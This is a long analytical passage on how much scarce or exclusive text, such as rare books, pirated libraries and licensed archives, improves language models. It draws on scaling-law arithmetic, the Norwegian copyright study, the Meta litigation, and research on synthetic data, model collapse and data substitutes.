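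Capable models can often recognize human writing that they have never seen. GPT-4o chose correctly 78 per cent of the time for books published after its training data ended, while random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore compared each model's scores on those books with its scores on older ones that it might have trained on.

The summary measure is the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one, so 0.5 means no difference. On paywalled text, that chance was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.54 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-4o comparison used 24 of the books, 19 older and five newer, which make 95 pairs. The older book scored higher in about 78 of them.

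With only five newer books, the 95 per cent interval is wide, running from 0.60 (barely better than chance) to 0.96 (almost perfect separation). Two of the five had draft chapters available before the cutoff, so GPT-4o may have trained on part of them, which would make 0.82 too low. Only 1.4 per cent of 5,000 shuffles of the labels "older" and "newer" separated the books as well as the real labels did. The result also held when other models wrote the paraphrases and when each book was left out in turn.

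GPT-4o's training data therefore probably included some paywalled O'Reilly text, but the test cannot show which books or how OpenAI got them. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, though excerpts quoted on other websites or pasted in by users could explain part of the recognition. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, runs the publisher, and a foundation bearing his name helped fund the work, as the paper discloses.

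The method will be harder to apply to rare books in large models. Morris and colleagues calculated that one standard test for whether a passage was in the training data does no better than chance on average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, which they say is true of all contemporary models. Rosenblat and colleagues got a stronger signal by averaging hundreds of paragraphs per book, but their score fell to 0.64 for single paragraphs. A regulator investigating a company's use of a rare book would learn more from the company's scanning logs and training files than from questioning its chatbot.

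### Who still controls the text

A company that keeps the scan can rewrite the text for training, use it again for every later model or let its chatbot look things up in it. For a rare text, lookup is likely to be the most dependable of these, since Kandpal and colleagues found that a model relies less on having seen a fact often in training if it retrieves a relevant document when asked. None of this is possible with the weights alone. If a company pulped the last paper copy of an obscure book and later deleted the scan, nobody could rebuild the book from the model.

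The company has less control over what its chatbot tells people. If the chatbot gives a geologist a useful answer based on an unpublished mining survey, the geologist can put it in a report, and a competitor can ask the same question or train on the answers. Filters can stop the chatbot from reciting pages, but if they also blocked the facts that make the survey valuable, the chatbot would be useless to the geologist. The company can keep private only what users don't draw out: the exact wording, the sources in the footnotes, and the pages that nobody knows to ask about.

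## How much scarce text improves a model

A developer that keeps a text private gains a commercial advantage only if adding the text to its training corpus makes its models noticeably better. The size of that improvement is the text's marginal value.

Added text can improve a model's general ability, so that it reasons, writes code or drafts prose better on any subject. It can also extend the model's coverage, so that the model knows something found only in that text. A shelf of well-edited novels might improve a model's prose without teaching it any facts that people would look up. The 1975 checklist of languages that Brown sold would not improve a model's reasoning, but it might let the model name a language that it otherwise could not.

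### What the scaling law predicts

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model from the same project, which also produced the rule of 20 tokens per weight. The formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty per token during training. N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the corpus. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is not perfectly predictable. A and B are constants that set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those terms shrink as the model or the corpus grows. More text reduces only the last term, B/D^β.

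The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3.1, D^β is roughly 66,000, so the data term is 2,085 divided by 66,000, or 0.032. Growing the corpus by 1 per cent reduces the term by about 0.36 per cent (1.01^−0.3658 = 0.9964). Growing it by two thirds, to 25 trillion tokens, reduces the term by about 17 per cent.

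| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Data term at 15 trillion tokens | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Fall in loss from 1 per cent more text | 0.00020 | 0.00011 |
| Fall in loss from two thirds more text | 0.0098 | 0.0054 |

A model with a trillion weights has a total loss of about 1.88 under the corrected constants, so it typically gives the right next token a probability of 15.24 per cent. Training it on two thirds more text raises that to 15.32 per cent. One per cent more text raises it by about a fiftieth as much.

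Enlarging the corpus by one per cent takes 150 billion tokens, or about a million modern books. Enlarging it by two thirds takes 10 trillion tokens, close to the upper estimate for the 40 million books Google has scanned. The two million books in Anthropic's scanning plan would lower the loss by about 0.0002, and one book would lower it by about a ten-billionth.

Small changes in loss can still matter. Nobody can remove E, so a larger model and more text can together remove at most another 0.064, and the two-thirds increase removes about 8 per cent of that. The formula also doesn't predict how much better the model's answers will be, since whether an answer is right often depends on a few tokens.

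The numbers are also extrapolations, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the corpus in this example. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of B at more than half its value, and *Ambiguous Fits* describes the broader problem that quite different constants fit the same runs about equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that forecasts are reliable only if the test runs cover a wide range of ratios of tokens to weights.

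The formula also assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula without that assumption. On one set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors were more than twice as large as the newer formula's when both were used to predict the effect of more text than the fit had covered.

### Whether all tokens are equal

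D is the number of tokens, so a page of spam adds as much to it as a page of a scholarly monograph. Defenders of rare text argue that some tokens are worth more than others, and they are partly right. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues which found that a developer with better text needs fewer tokens per weight. Developers also now routinely and carefully filter web pages, which would be pointless if every token were worth the same.

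Scanned books would have to be vastly more useful per token than ordinary text, though, to produce a large gain in general ability. If each token from a scanned book were worth ten ordinary tokens, two million books would count as 2.8 trillion tokens and lower the loss by about 0.002, well short of what two thirds more ordinary text would achieve.

Better coverage of a rare subject barely changes a model's average loss over all text. If a subject made up one token in 100,000 of the text on which researchers measure the loss, and a rare archive halved the model's loss on that subject, the average would fall by less than 0.00001, about a twelfth of the effect of 1 per cent more ordinary text. A scaling law would therefore show almost none of the model's large improvement on that subject.

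### Norway's books and newspapers

Before designing a compensation scheme for authors, the Norwegian government asked the National Library to find out how much their work improves language models. The library has digitized almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the newspapers under the country's legal deposit law. A private company with that collection would have data its rivals could hardly match.

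*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes 17 models with 7 billion weights each. The two main ones started from random weights. One trained on 40 billion words of web pages, public documents, code and openly available books and newspapers. The other trained on 82 billion words, which added 26 billion words of copyright-protected books and newspapers, along with more foreign text to keep the languages in proportion. Each trained on 256 billion tokens, so the first went through its corpus about three times and the second about twice.

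The researchers scored the models on 28 tasks, including reading comprehension, translation, summarizing and general knowledge. They then continued training the first model separately on nine selections of the protected text. The table shows the average change in score, as a percentage of the first model's score, where the researchers reported it in detail.

| Protected text added | Change in average score |
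|---|---|
| All of it, in a model trained from the start | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Newspapers raised the score about twice as much as non-fiction books did, and fiction lowered it. But the model with added fiction wrote more varied prose, and de la Rosa and colleagues think Norwegian needs better tests of creative writing and plot understanding before anyone can judge what novels contribute.

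Some of the gains in the lower rows may come from extra training, because the follow-on models trained for about 16 per cent longer than the baseline model. Extra training does not explain the 6.73 per cent figure, since both main models trained on the same number of tokens, but that figure does include the effect of the extra foreign text.

Although Norwegian text is scarce, the gain from adding protected text almost disappeared when De la Rosa and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on English. The model without the protected text scored highest on world knowledge, and training on sample instructions narrowed the overall gap further. The researchers suggest either that a model with enough text gains little from more of it, or that Mistral's undisclosed corpus already contained similar material. Both explanations weaken the case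 for a lasting advantage, because the protected text would add little under the first and would not be exclusive under the second.

After seeing the results, some of the rights holders objected to the release of the models that had trained on their newspapers. The researchers removed about a billion words, or 2.5 per cent of the smaller corpus, and trained again. The new models performed about as well as the old ones. That fits the scaling law, which predicts almost no effect from a change of that size. It also shows that a developer loses little when one group of publishers withholds its text but everyone else's is available.

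### What Meta learned from pirated books

Much less is public about tests inside the large AI companies, but a lawsuit revealed some of Meta's. Thirteen writers, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued the company for using pirated books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

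One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Chhabria explained that books are useful because they are usually better written than web pages, and because their length and consistent style and structure help a model learn to work with large amounts of text at once.

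In October 2022, Meta downloaded LibGen for its first experiment on whether books were valuable enough to license. The writers' lawyers quoted Meta's conclusion in their *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). For LibGen's fiction, "the upside from using these is negligible", while the legal limitations were significant. The quoted passage contains no scores, but the result resembles the Norwegian one for novels. Standard tests of the period measured knowledge and reasoning, so both experiments could have missed an improvement in storytelling.

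In spring 2023 Meta reversed its decision and approved LibGen for training. The reversal suggests the company expected some benefit from the wider collection, which also holds textbooks and scientific papers. It doesn't show that Meta expected a large benefit, because the files were free.

Meta then decided what to buy based on what it already had. An engineer compared one publisher's catalogue with LibGen, found about 90 per cent of it there, and concluded that Meta did not need the deal. In 2024 the company downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger collection of pirate libraries, and estimated that it still had only 5 per cent of the world's books. It decided to approach the publishers with the most titles it lacked. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue more generally that a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already holds. A rare archive is worth most to a developer with nothing like it, and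 a second archive on the same subject is worth less.

In court, each side made arguments that were in tension with each other. Meta (2025) cited its expert Lyle Ungar's view that any single book contributes negligibly to a model, yet it defended copying millions of whole books as reasonable for building a useful one. Although the writers called their books especially valuable, their lawyers pointed out that Meta had built models without LibGen and said the benefit of piracy was to make Llama "marginally better" than some competitors.

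These positions conflict less than they seem to. The scaling law predicts a negligible effect from a single book, as Ungar argued, but a measurable one from tens of millions of books. Both sides also had money at stake. A negligible value per book supported Meta's argument that no market for licences could exist, while the writers needed to show that books were valuable enough to license but not so essential that Meta had to pirate them. Meta's private decisions are better evidence than either argument, and they suggest that the benefit was worth pursuing when the text was free.

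Meta later went further, aiming in a June 2024 strategy document to license 10 to 20 per cent of the text for Llama 4, whose training set eventually reached 30 trillion tokens. Leaving out that share would raise the loss by only 0.001 to 0.002 if the licensed text were average, so Meta probably expected it to be better than average or to contain things that the rest lacked. In the same document, Meta conceded that no reasonable budget could license the tens of trillions of good tokens that an advanced model needs. Another document described licensing deals as a "surgical lever" for obtaining small amounts of necessary data that Meta could not get in other ways, which suggests that Meta wanted coverage much more than volume.

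### What prices reveal

The high prices paid for text look like evidence that it improves models a lot. HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title is nearly five cents a word for a modern book of about 106,000 words, far more than the cost of scanning a second-hand copy. Meta estimated that OpenAI was spending well over $230 million a year on licences.

But a licensed book contains the same words as a scanned one, so the buyer must be paying the difference for something else, most obviously legal safety. Microsoft agreed its deal with HarperCollins in November 2024, before any American court had decided whether training a language model was fair use. The rulings since then have not removed the risk. Two days after Alsup ruled for Anthropic, Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers in that case had not produced evidence of harm to their sales, but he wrote that copying protected works for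 training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Since damages can reach $150,000 a work, paying $5,000 to guard against a lawsuit looks reasonable.

Legal strategy can also limit what developers spend on text. The writers' lawyers quoted an internal Meta warning that licensing even one book would undermine the company's argument for fair use. A developer may refuse to pay for text that it values highly, so the absence of a deal is weak evidence that books are worthless.

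Companies sometimes pay for text that they already have the right to copy and could collect themselves. Meta's economic expert, Sinkinson, gave the example of a company that paid for access to court opinions in the public domain. The company presumably wanted to avoid collecting, cleaning and organizing the text itself. News licences often cover retrieval as well as training, so their price is a poor measure of how much an archive adds in training.

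Licences would also take up so little of the largest developers' budgets that these developers might well buy them for a modest or uncertain improvement. A comparison with computing suggests that ordinary text should command a low price. A developer with 1 per cent more computing for a training run could train on a million extra books or train a model with 1 per cent more weights. Under the corrected constants, with a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens, either choice lowers the loss by about 0.00011, so the developer would have almost no reason to pay for the books if they were worth only as much as average web text. A price of $5,000 a title must reflect better quality, coverage, legal safety or convenience, and the price alone cannot show how much each contributes.

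### Specialist corpora

Exclusive text seems not to have given Bloomberg, the financial data company, a lasting advantage in finance, even though a specialist field is a likely place for one. In 2023 the company introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights trained on its financial archive as well as general text. The model beat GPT-3 on finance tasks when it came out, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overtook it within a year, the Wharton professor Kartik Hosanagar told a conference audience, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

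The finance tasks mostly tested skills, such as judging the tone of a headline or picking out company names, that a generally stronger model can have without Bloomberg's archive. They were a poor test of whether BloombergGPT had learned facts that only Bloomberg had recorded. The episode is good evidence that specialist text cannot keep a model ahead of better general models on tasks like these, but it doesn't show how the models would compare on questions that only the archive can answer.

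Clear counterexamples since 2025 are hard to find in law, medicine or science, although buyers in all three fields want specialist text. In law, the start-up Ross Intelligence copied the summaries that editors write for Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing research tool. In February 2025, the judge in the resulting case recognized a potential market for such material as training data for legal AI. But the underlying court opinions are public, so a competitor could write its own summaries.

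Medical records are a stronger candidate for a lasting advantage because competitors cannot reconstruct them from public sources. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a deal worth $200 million over three years for anonymized patient and genetic data from Tempus, an American health-data company, but the deal was not exclusive. In science, Wiley has licensed its publications to several buyers, so any resulting improvement was not limited to one developer's models.

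None of these deals is evidence of a lead like the one BloombergGPT briefly had. To show such a lead, researchers would have to compare a specialist model with the best general models of the same year on questions that depend on the private material. They would also have to separate the effect of training on that material from the effect of letting the model look it up.

### What common tests miss

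The evidence on general ability is fairly consistent. Extra text of the usual kind only slightly improves a model already trained on trillions of tokens, and curated books and newspapers help most when a model has little other training data. There is much less evidence on coverage because most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, barely measure it.

Benchmark writers need questions with agreed answers, and they usually take them from school and university subjects, popular trivia or widely read sources. Many documents contain those answers, so a model can answer without a particular rare book and gets no credit for having trained on it. If one question in a 1,000-question test concerned the languages of western New Guinea, complete knowledge of them would raise the score by one question. Changing the model's instructions or rerunning the test could easily move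 the score by more.

Coverage would not be difficult to test directly. A developer or library could choose a set of obscure books, write questions that only those books answer, and put them to two models that differ only in whether they trained on the books. About 700 questions would distinguish a model that answers 10 per cent correctly from one that answers 15 per cent. Both models would also need equal access to other sources during the test, since a fact in an obscure book may also appear in a journal article.

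A company could profit from such an advantage without improving its position in the general market. For example, buying and scanning 10,000 scarce technical books at $110 each, the average price of the four that Brown sold, would cost $1.1 million. If 5,000 specialists each paid $1,000 a year for a model that had learned their contents, the company would recover that cost in under three months. But the revenue of $5 million a year would cover only 0.05 per cent of a $10 billion AI budget.

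## What rivals can use instead

A developer that cannot get a scarce text may not need it. It can train its model more times on the text it already has, use a model to rewrite that text or generate more, pay people to write practice problems, use free collections, or have its model look up documents when a user asks a question. It can also train on the answers of a rival's stronger model, which is called distillation. Most of these substitutes help a developer that is short of text in general, but few help one that lacks particular facts.

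### Training on the same text again

Researchers call one run through a corpus an epoch, or pass. To price a second pass, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, first trained small models once on different amounts of fresh web text, which gave them a curve of loss against quantity. They then trained the same models several times on a fixed amount and read off the curve how much fresh text would have given the same loss. The value of a repeated token is

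η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total number the model trains on, counting repeats, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same result. If training twice on a billion tokens works as well as training once on 1.9 billion fresh ones, a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

A token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much in a second pass as a fresh one, and less in later passes. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per weight. That is four or five passes for a model trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and about ten at 300 tokens per weight. The model trained on text from before 1913 had about 19 tokens per weight and went through its corpus 2.6 times, well short of the four or five passes at which repeated tokens fall to half value.

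This helps explain why published advice on repeating training data varies. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) traces the common four-pass limit to a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, and contrasts it with Microsoft's Phi-4, which kept improving for up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

Larger models benefit less from repeating a small corpus. On a fixed billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. The extra loss from repetition grows roughly in proportion to (R − 1)N/U, where R is the number of passes, N the number of weights and U the number of unique tokens, so each repeat adds more loss when a developer enlarges its model without finding more text. The largest models today also use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides many of the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token.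 Each group trains on only part of the corpus, so it overfits sooner, learning the particular text instead of general patterns. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) puts the practical limit for such models at about two passes. That figure comes from practitioners' experience, and nobody has published a test like Chai and Xiong's on a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

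Past a certain point, repeating the training text makes a model worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens, about as much text as 530 modern books. Its loss on unseen text was lowest at pass 16 and rose after that. When they replaced 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the original text, the lowest loss came at pass 28 and fell from 4.02 to 3.84. Combining a little of this noise with two other changes, training on some passages backwards and predicting tokens further ahead, reduced it to 3.81. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that strong weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, cut the penalty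 for repetition by about 70 per cent.

Training repeatedly on the same data also limits what owners can charge for ordinary text. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculates that as text gets more expensive, the cheapest training plan uses a smaller corpus and more passes over it.

Training on the same data repeatedly cannot extend the world's supply much beyond the forecasts, because Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock already includes several passes. Repetition also adds no facts that the data didn't already contain.

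### Rewriting text and generating more

Synthetic data comes from a model that either rewords existing documents or writes new ones. In Tramel's example of rewording, a sentence about California's electricity generation in 2019 becomes a different sentence with the same year, total and solar share. Training on varied wordings of a fact helps a model recall it. To generate new text, a developer typically gives a model a topic and asks for something like a textbook chapter.

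The best-measured results come from mixing synthetic text with human writing.

| Experiment | Synthetic text | Best share of the corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Reworded web pages | About 30 per cent | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone |
| Meta, 2025 | New textbook chapters | 33 per cent did better than 67 | Beats web text only after about 20 billion tokens |
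| Hugging Face, 2026 | Web pages turned into tables, tutorials, maths problems and questions with answers | 60 to 80 per cent | Average test score of 16.8, against 13.8 for filtered web text |

The Meta figures come from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for which Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. The Hugging Face figures come from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, for which Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) mostly used models with 1.2 billion weights.

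The best shares differ largely because Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human writing, while Niklaus and colleagues measured test scores. Rewriting a web page as questions and answers makes it look more like a test, as Niklaus and colleagues warn, and their tables made the model worse at one test of everyday common sense. Kang and colleagues also compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages, so part of the fivefold to tenfold gain comes from cleaning up bad text, which filtering could also do.

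Training on synthetic text alone gave worse results. Niklaus and colleagues tried four formats, and for each one a half-synthetic mix beat synthetic text alone, scoring 14.3 against 12.3 for tutorials. Kang and colleagues found that, used alone, reworded text was no better than web text and textbook chapters were notably worse. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), which generated documents differently, also got its best model from a mixture.

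Rewriting can also make poor text useful for training. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality corpus with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. A rival without access to an expensive archive could therefore rewrite and use web pages that it would otherwise discard.

Rewriting text with a model is also cheap. Hugging Face's finished dataset has 486 billion tokens, as many as 3.4 million modern books. Producing it took about 14,700 graphics processor hours, or $37,000 to $44,000 at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Tramel assumes. Buying and scanning two million books would cost roughly 500 times as much. The model that did the rewriting had only 1.7 billion weights, and larger ones mostly gave no better results.

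Developers already use synthetic data on a huge scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mixture of 20 trillion. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, of which about 6.5 trillion were reworded web pages and about 1 trillion were in languages other than English. The report does not give the synthetic share of the final mixture, but it would be about two fifths if all of DatologyAI's output went in. Arcee is much smaller than the leading developers, yet its corpus is larger than the one Meta used for Llama 3.1.

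The limits of synthetic data are clearest when it is generated from narrow source material. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. A model with about 600 million weights trained only on SYNTH scored within 5 points of Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size on multiple-choice tests, and within 1 point on open-ended ones. It fell well behind on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps. The paper attributes this gap to the small number of source texts.

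Researchers disagree about how good SYNTH is as training data. The SYNTH paper reports that it beat both a Wikipedia corpus and a corpus of educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points. But in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, it scored 10.0 and filtered web text scored 13.8. The tests used different training lengths and question formats, so neither is conclusive.

### Model collapse

Some researchers worry that training on synthetic text will gradually ruin models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model reproduces common things more reliably than rare ones. Suppose one passage in a million mentions a particular language, and a model writes a million passages to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the language is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. If none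 does, a successor trained only on those passages cannot recover it. Over many generations the rare subjects disappear first, followed by most of the variety.

To test this, the researchers took a Meta model with 125 million weights and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34 after training on the real articles and 20 to 28 points higher after training on generated ones. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original articles into each round, the models got only slightly worse.

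Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers keep their old text when they collect more. They trained a series of small models and found that loss rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the original data. Making the purely synthetic dataset larger each time slowed the rise but did not stop it, so the benefit came from keeping the original text.

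They also proved the result for a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, generation i adds an error proportional to 1/i², because each new batch is a smaller share of the collection. The total error then stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64).

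The language experiments were an easy test, though. Their "real" data consisted of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and no model had more than 125 million weights. They show that a series of models can stay near its starting point, but are weak evidence about whether it would keep obscure human knowledge. In the same study, image models that accumulated data still got slowly worse.

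Other results are less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulated synthetic data left a model worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a proof that if even 0.1 per cent of the training data is synthetic, a model can stop improving as it gets more data. Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the research, and a model that is slightly worse than it might have been has collapsed under some of them but not others.

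Results from actual training matter more to developers than the proofs. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from reworded text over a single generation, but they saw the predicted pattern with generated textbooks. Arcee and others train on trillions of synthetic tokens and still get strong models. They mostly use reworded human writing, which takes its rare facts from the original page rather than from a model's memory.

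### The premium on books printed before 2022

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers who collected text before language models became common may have a "first mover advantage". Books printed before late 2022 seem to offer the same advantage, since they contain no text from ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This estimate is higher than the earlier figure for new pages would suggest, partly because it includes pages that people wrote and then edited with AI.

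Even so, the premium for being free of AI text is probably small. Any developer can download Common Crawl's older archives, which hold many trillions of tokens from before 2022, and three quarters of current pages still appear to be written by humans. If keeping the original text in the mixture is enough to prevent collapse, every serious developer already has the text it needs. A printed date does save developers from having to filter out AI text. Without correction, the detector used in the web study flagged too many pages even from the years before commercial chatbots, so a developer that filters with it discards some human writing.

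Human writing about events since 2022 is harder to replace because old books and archives don't contain it. Newspapers, journals and publishers that can show who wrote their text therefore have more to sell, whereas an old book earns a premium mainly for its content.

### Practice tasks and paid experts

A developer can also train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method, reinforcement learning, doesn't need written solutions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned this way, and its score on a competition mathematics exam rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

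Maths and code suit the method best. SYNTH's developers made many exercises from each of about 3,000 maths templates by changing the numbers at random and recalculating the answers. Developers can check code by running it. Models can also train on worked reasoning much earlier in training. Tramel cites a 2025 study by Akter and colleagues in which a model with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, a fifth of them reasoning examples. Its score on coding tests rose from 41 to 50 per cent.

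Where a program cannot check the answer, developers pay specialists to write problems, model answers or marking schemes. Assuming an expert charges $100 an hour and spends five hours on each task, 10,000 tasks would cost $5 million, a fiftieth of the $250 million estimated for a broad portfolio of licences. A well-funded start-up could afford this, but it would use up the whole annual budget of the university laboratory in the earlier comparison.

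Goldstein and Salib are right that this moves competition away from text, but experts' time is scarce too. Many developers can use the same text, while an hour that a surgeon sells to one developer is unavailable to the others. A contract can also forbid the surgeon to write similar tasks for anyone else. A rival can hire another surgeon, but in a field with thirty specialists worldwide, one company could hire most of them, which would exclude competitors more effectively than buying the specialists' books.

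The tasks still depend on what the experts know. A linguist can write good questions about the languages of western New Guinea only if they know those languages or have the 1975 checklist.

### Free collections and pirate libraries

Libraries and open-data projects have assembled large collections that a rival can use without buying a single book.

| Collection | Approximate size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
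| Institutional Books, from Harvard | 983,004 volumes, 242 billion tokens | Public domain, so mostly old |
| HathiTrust, a shared library of scanned books | More than 18 million volumes, perhaps 4.4 trillion tokens | Most are in copyright |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Open or public-domain material only |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes, perhaps 2 trillion tokens | Open or public-domain material only |

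Over a third of HathiTrust's volumes are in the public domain. If they are as long as Harvard's, they contain about 1.6 trillion tokens, but Google made most of the scans, and its terms restrict bulk copies to non-commercial research. In 2014, an American appeals court held that HathiTrust could offer full-text search of books in copyright and give copies to people who cannot read print. Researchers may run calculations on these books inside a secure system, but they cannot take the text away to train a model.

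Models trained only on openly licensed text perform respectably but are well behind the best. The Common Pile's builders trained two models with 7 billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, and found them competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which came out in 2023, two years before the Common Pile. Two trillion tokens is about 6 per cent of the size of DeepSeek's corpus. Rewriting the open text could make this data go further. *It's All Training* cites 2026 work by Nguyen and colleagues in which combining open data with instruction examples closed the gap for small models.

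Pirate collections such as LibGen and Anna's Archive offer many more modern books, also for free, but using them can expose developers to copyright damages. Buying and scanning 100,000 books at $11 each costs $1.1 million. If a developer downloads them from a pirate library and the owners have registered their copyrights, the minimum statutory damages of $750 a work would total $75 million. At the rate Anthropic paid in its settlement, the total would be $310 million, more than the assumed yearly budget of a well-funded start-up. Chhabria ruled for Meta even though it had trained on LibGen, but a small company cannot survive many losses of that size.

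Piracy weakens any claim that a digitized book is exclusive. Once a file is in LibGen, any developer willing to take the legal risk can get the same text.

### Contributing data without handing it over

Owners often refuse to share archives because they would lose control of them. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) offers a way around this. The researchers first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner downloads that model and copies the parts it will train, called an expert module. It trains the copy on its private text while the public module stays frozen beside it. The owner then sends back the new weights and keeps the documents.

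Because every owner trains against the same frozen public module, the separate modules can work together without joint training. A small component called a router selects which modules to use for each token. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's module and with it the influence of the owner's data, which can't be removed as cleanly from an ordinary model.

The researchers tested the method with seven datasets standing in for closed archives, including news, academic papers and Reddit posts. The average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one, a gain of 24 per cent, though the paper's headline figure is 41 per cent. Much of the gain came in maths, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and in code, which the public model had barely learned. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score rose from 55.9 to 60.4. In a smaller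 trial with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice the computing but 46.3 with the same amount, so sharing the documents brought no advantage at equal computing.

Some training text can leak through a model's weights. When given the openings of 10,000 maths documents, a model trained directly on the maths data reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents almost word for word, and the combined model reproduced 0.7 per cent. A model that had not trained on the data reproduced 0.1 per cent, probably because some openings have an obvious continuation. Owners with confidential records could add privacy protections during training.

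An owner can train a module at modest cost. The public model took 512 processors three days to train on a trillion tokens. An owner trains on 50 billion, a twentieth as many, which would cost about $5,000 at Tramel's prices, or perhaps twice that because two modules run at once. But 50 billion tokens is about 350,000 modern books, so the method suits a newspaper archive or a hospital network better than a single local history. The method also requires sharing the public model, so a company such as OpenAI would have to give owners the weights of its leading model before they could train modules for it.

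FlexOlmo makes it easier for an owner to supply several developers, but nothing stops an owner from selling its module to only one.

### Looking texts up

A chatbot can also answer from a document that its model never trained on. A search tool finds relevant passages, the software adds them to the user's question, and the model writes an answer from both. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that this is more dependable for obscure facts than relying on what the model learned in training.

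Current models can process a lot of text at once. Arcee's Trinity Large accepts inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, enough for three modern books. The 1975 checklist would fit eight times, assuming it is 60,000 tokens long. Developers also train models to use supplied sources. The SYNTH corpus includes questions with up to ten retrieved passages, so that the model learns when to rely on them instead of answering from memory.

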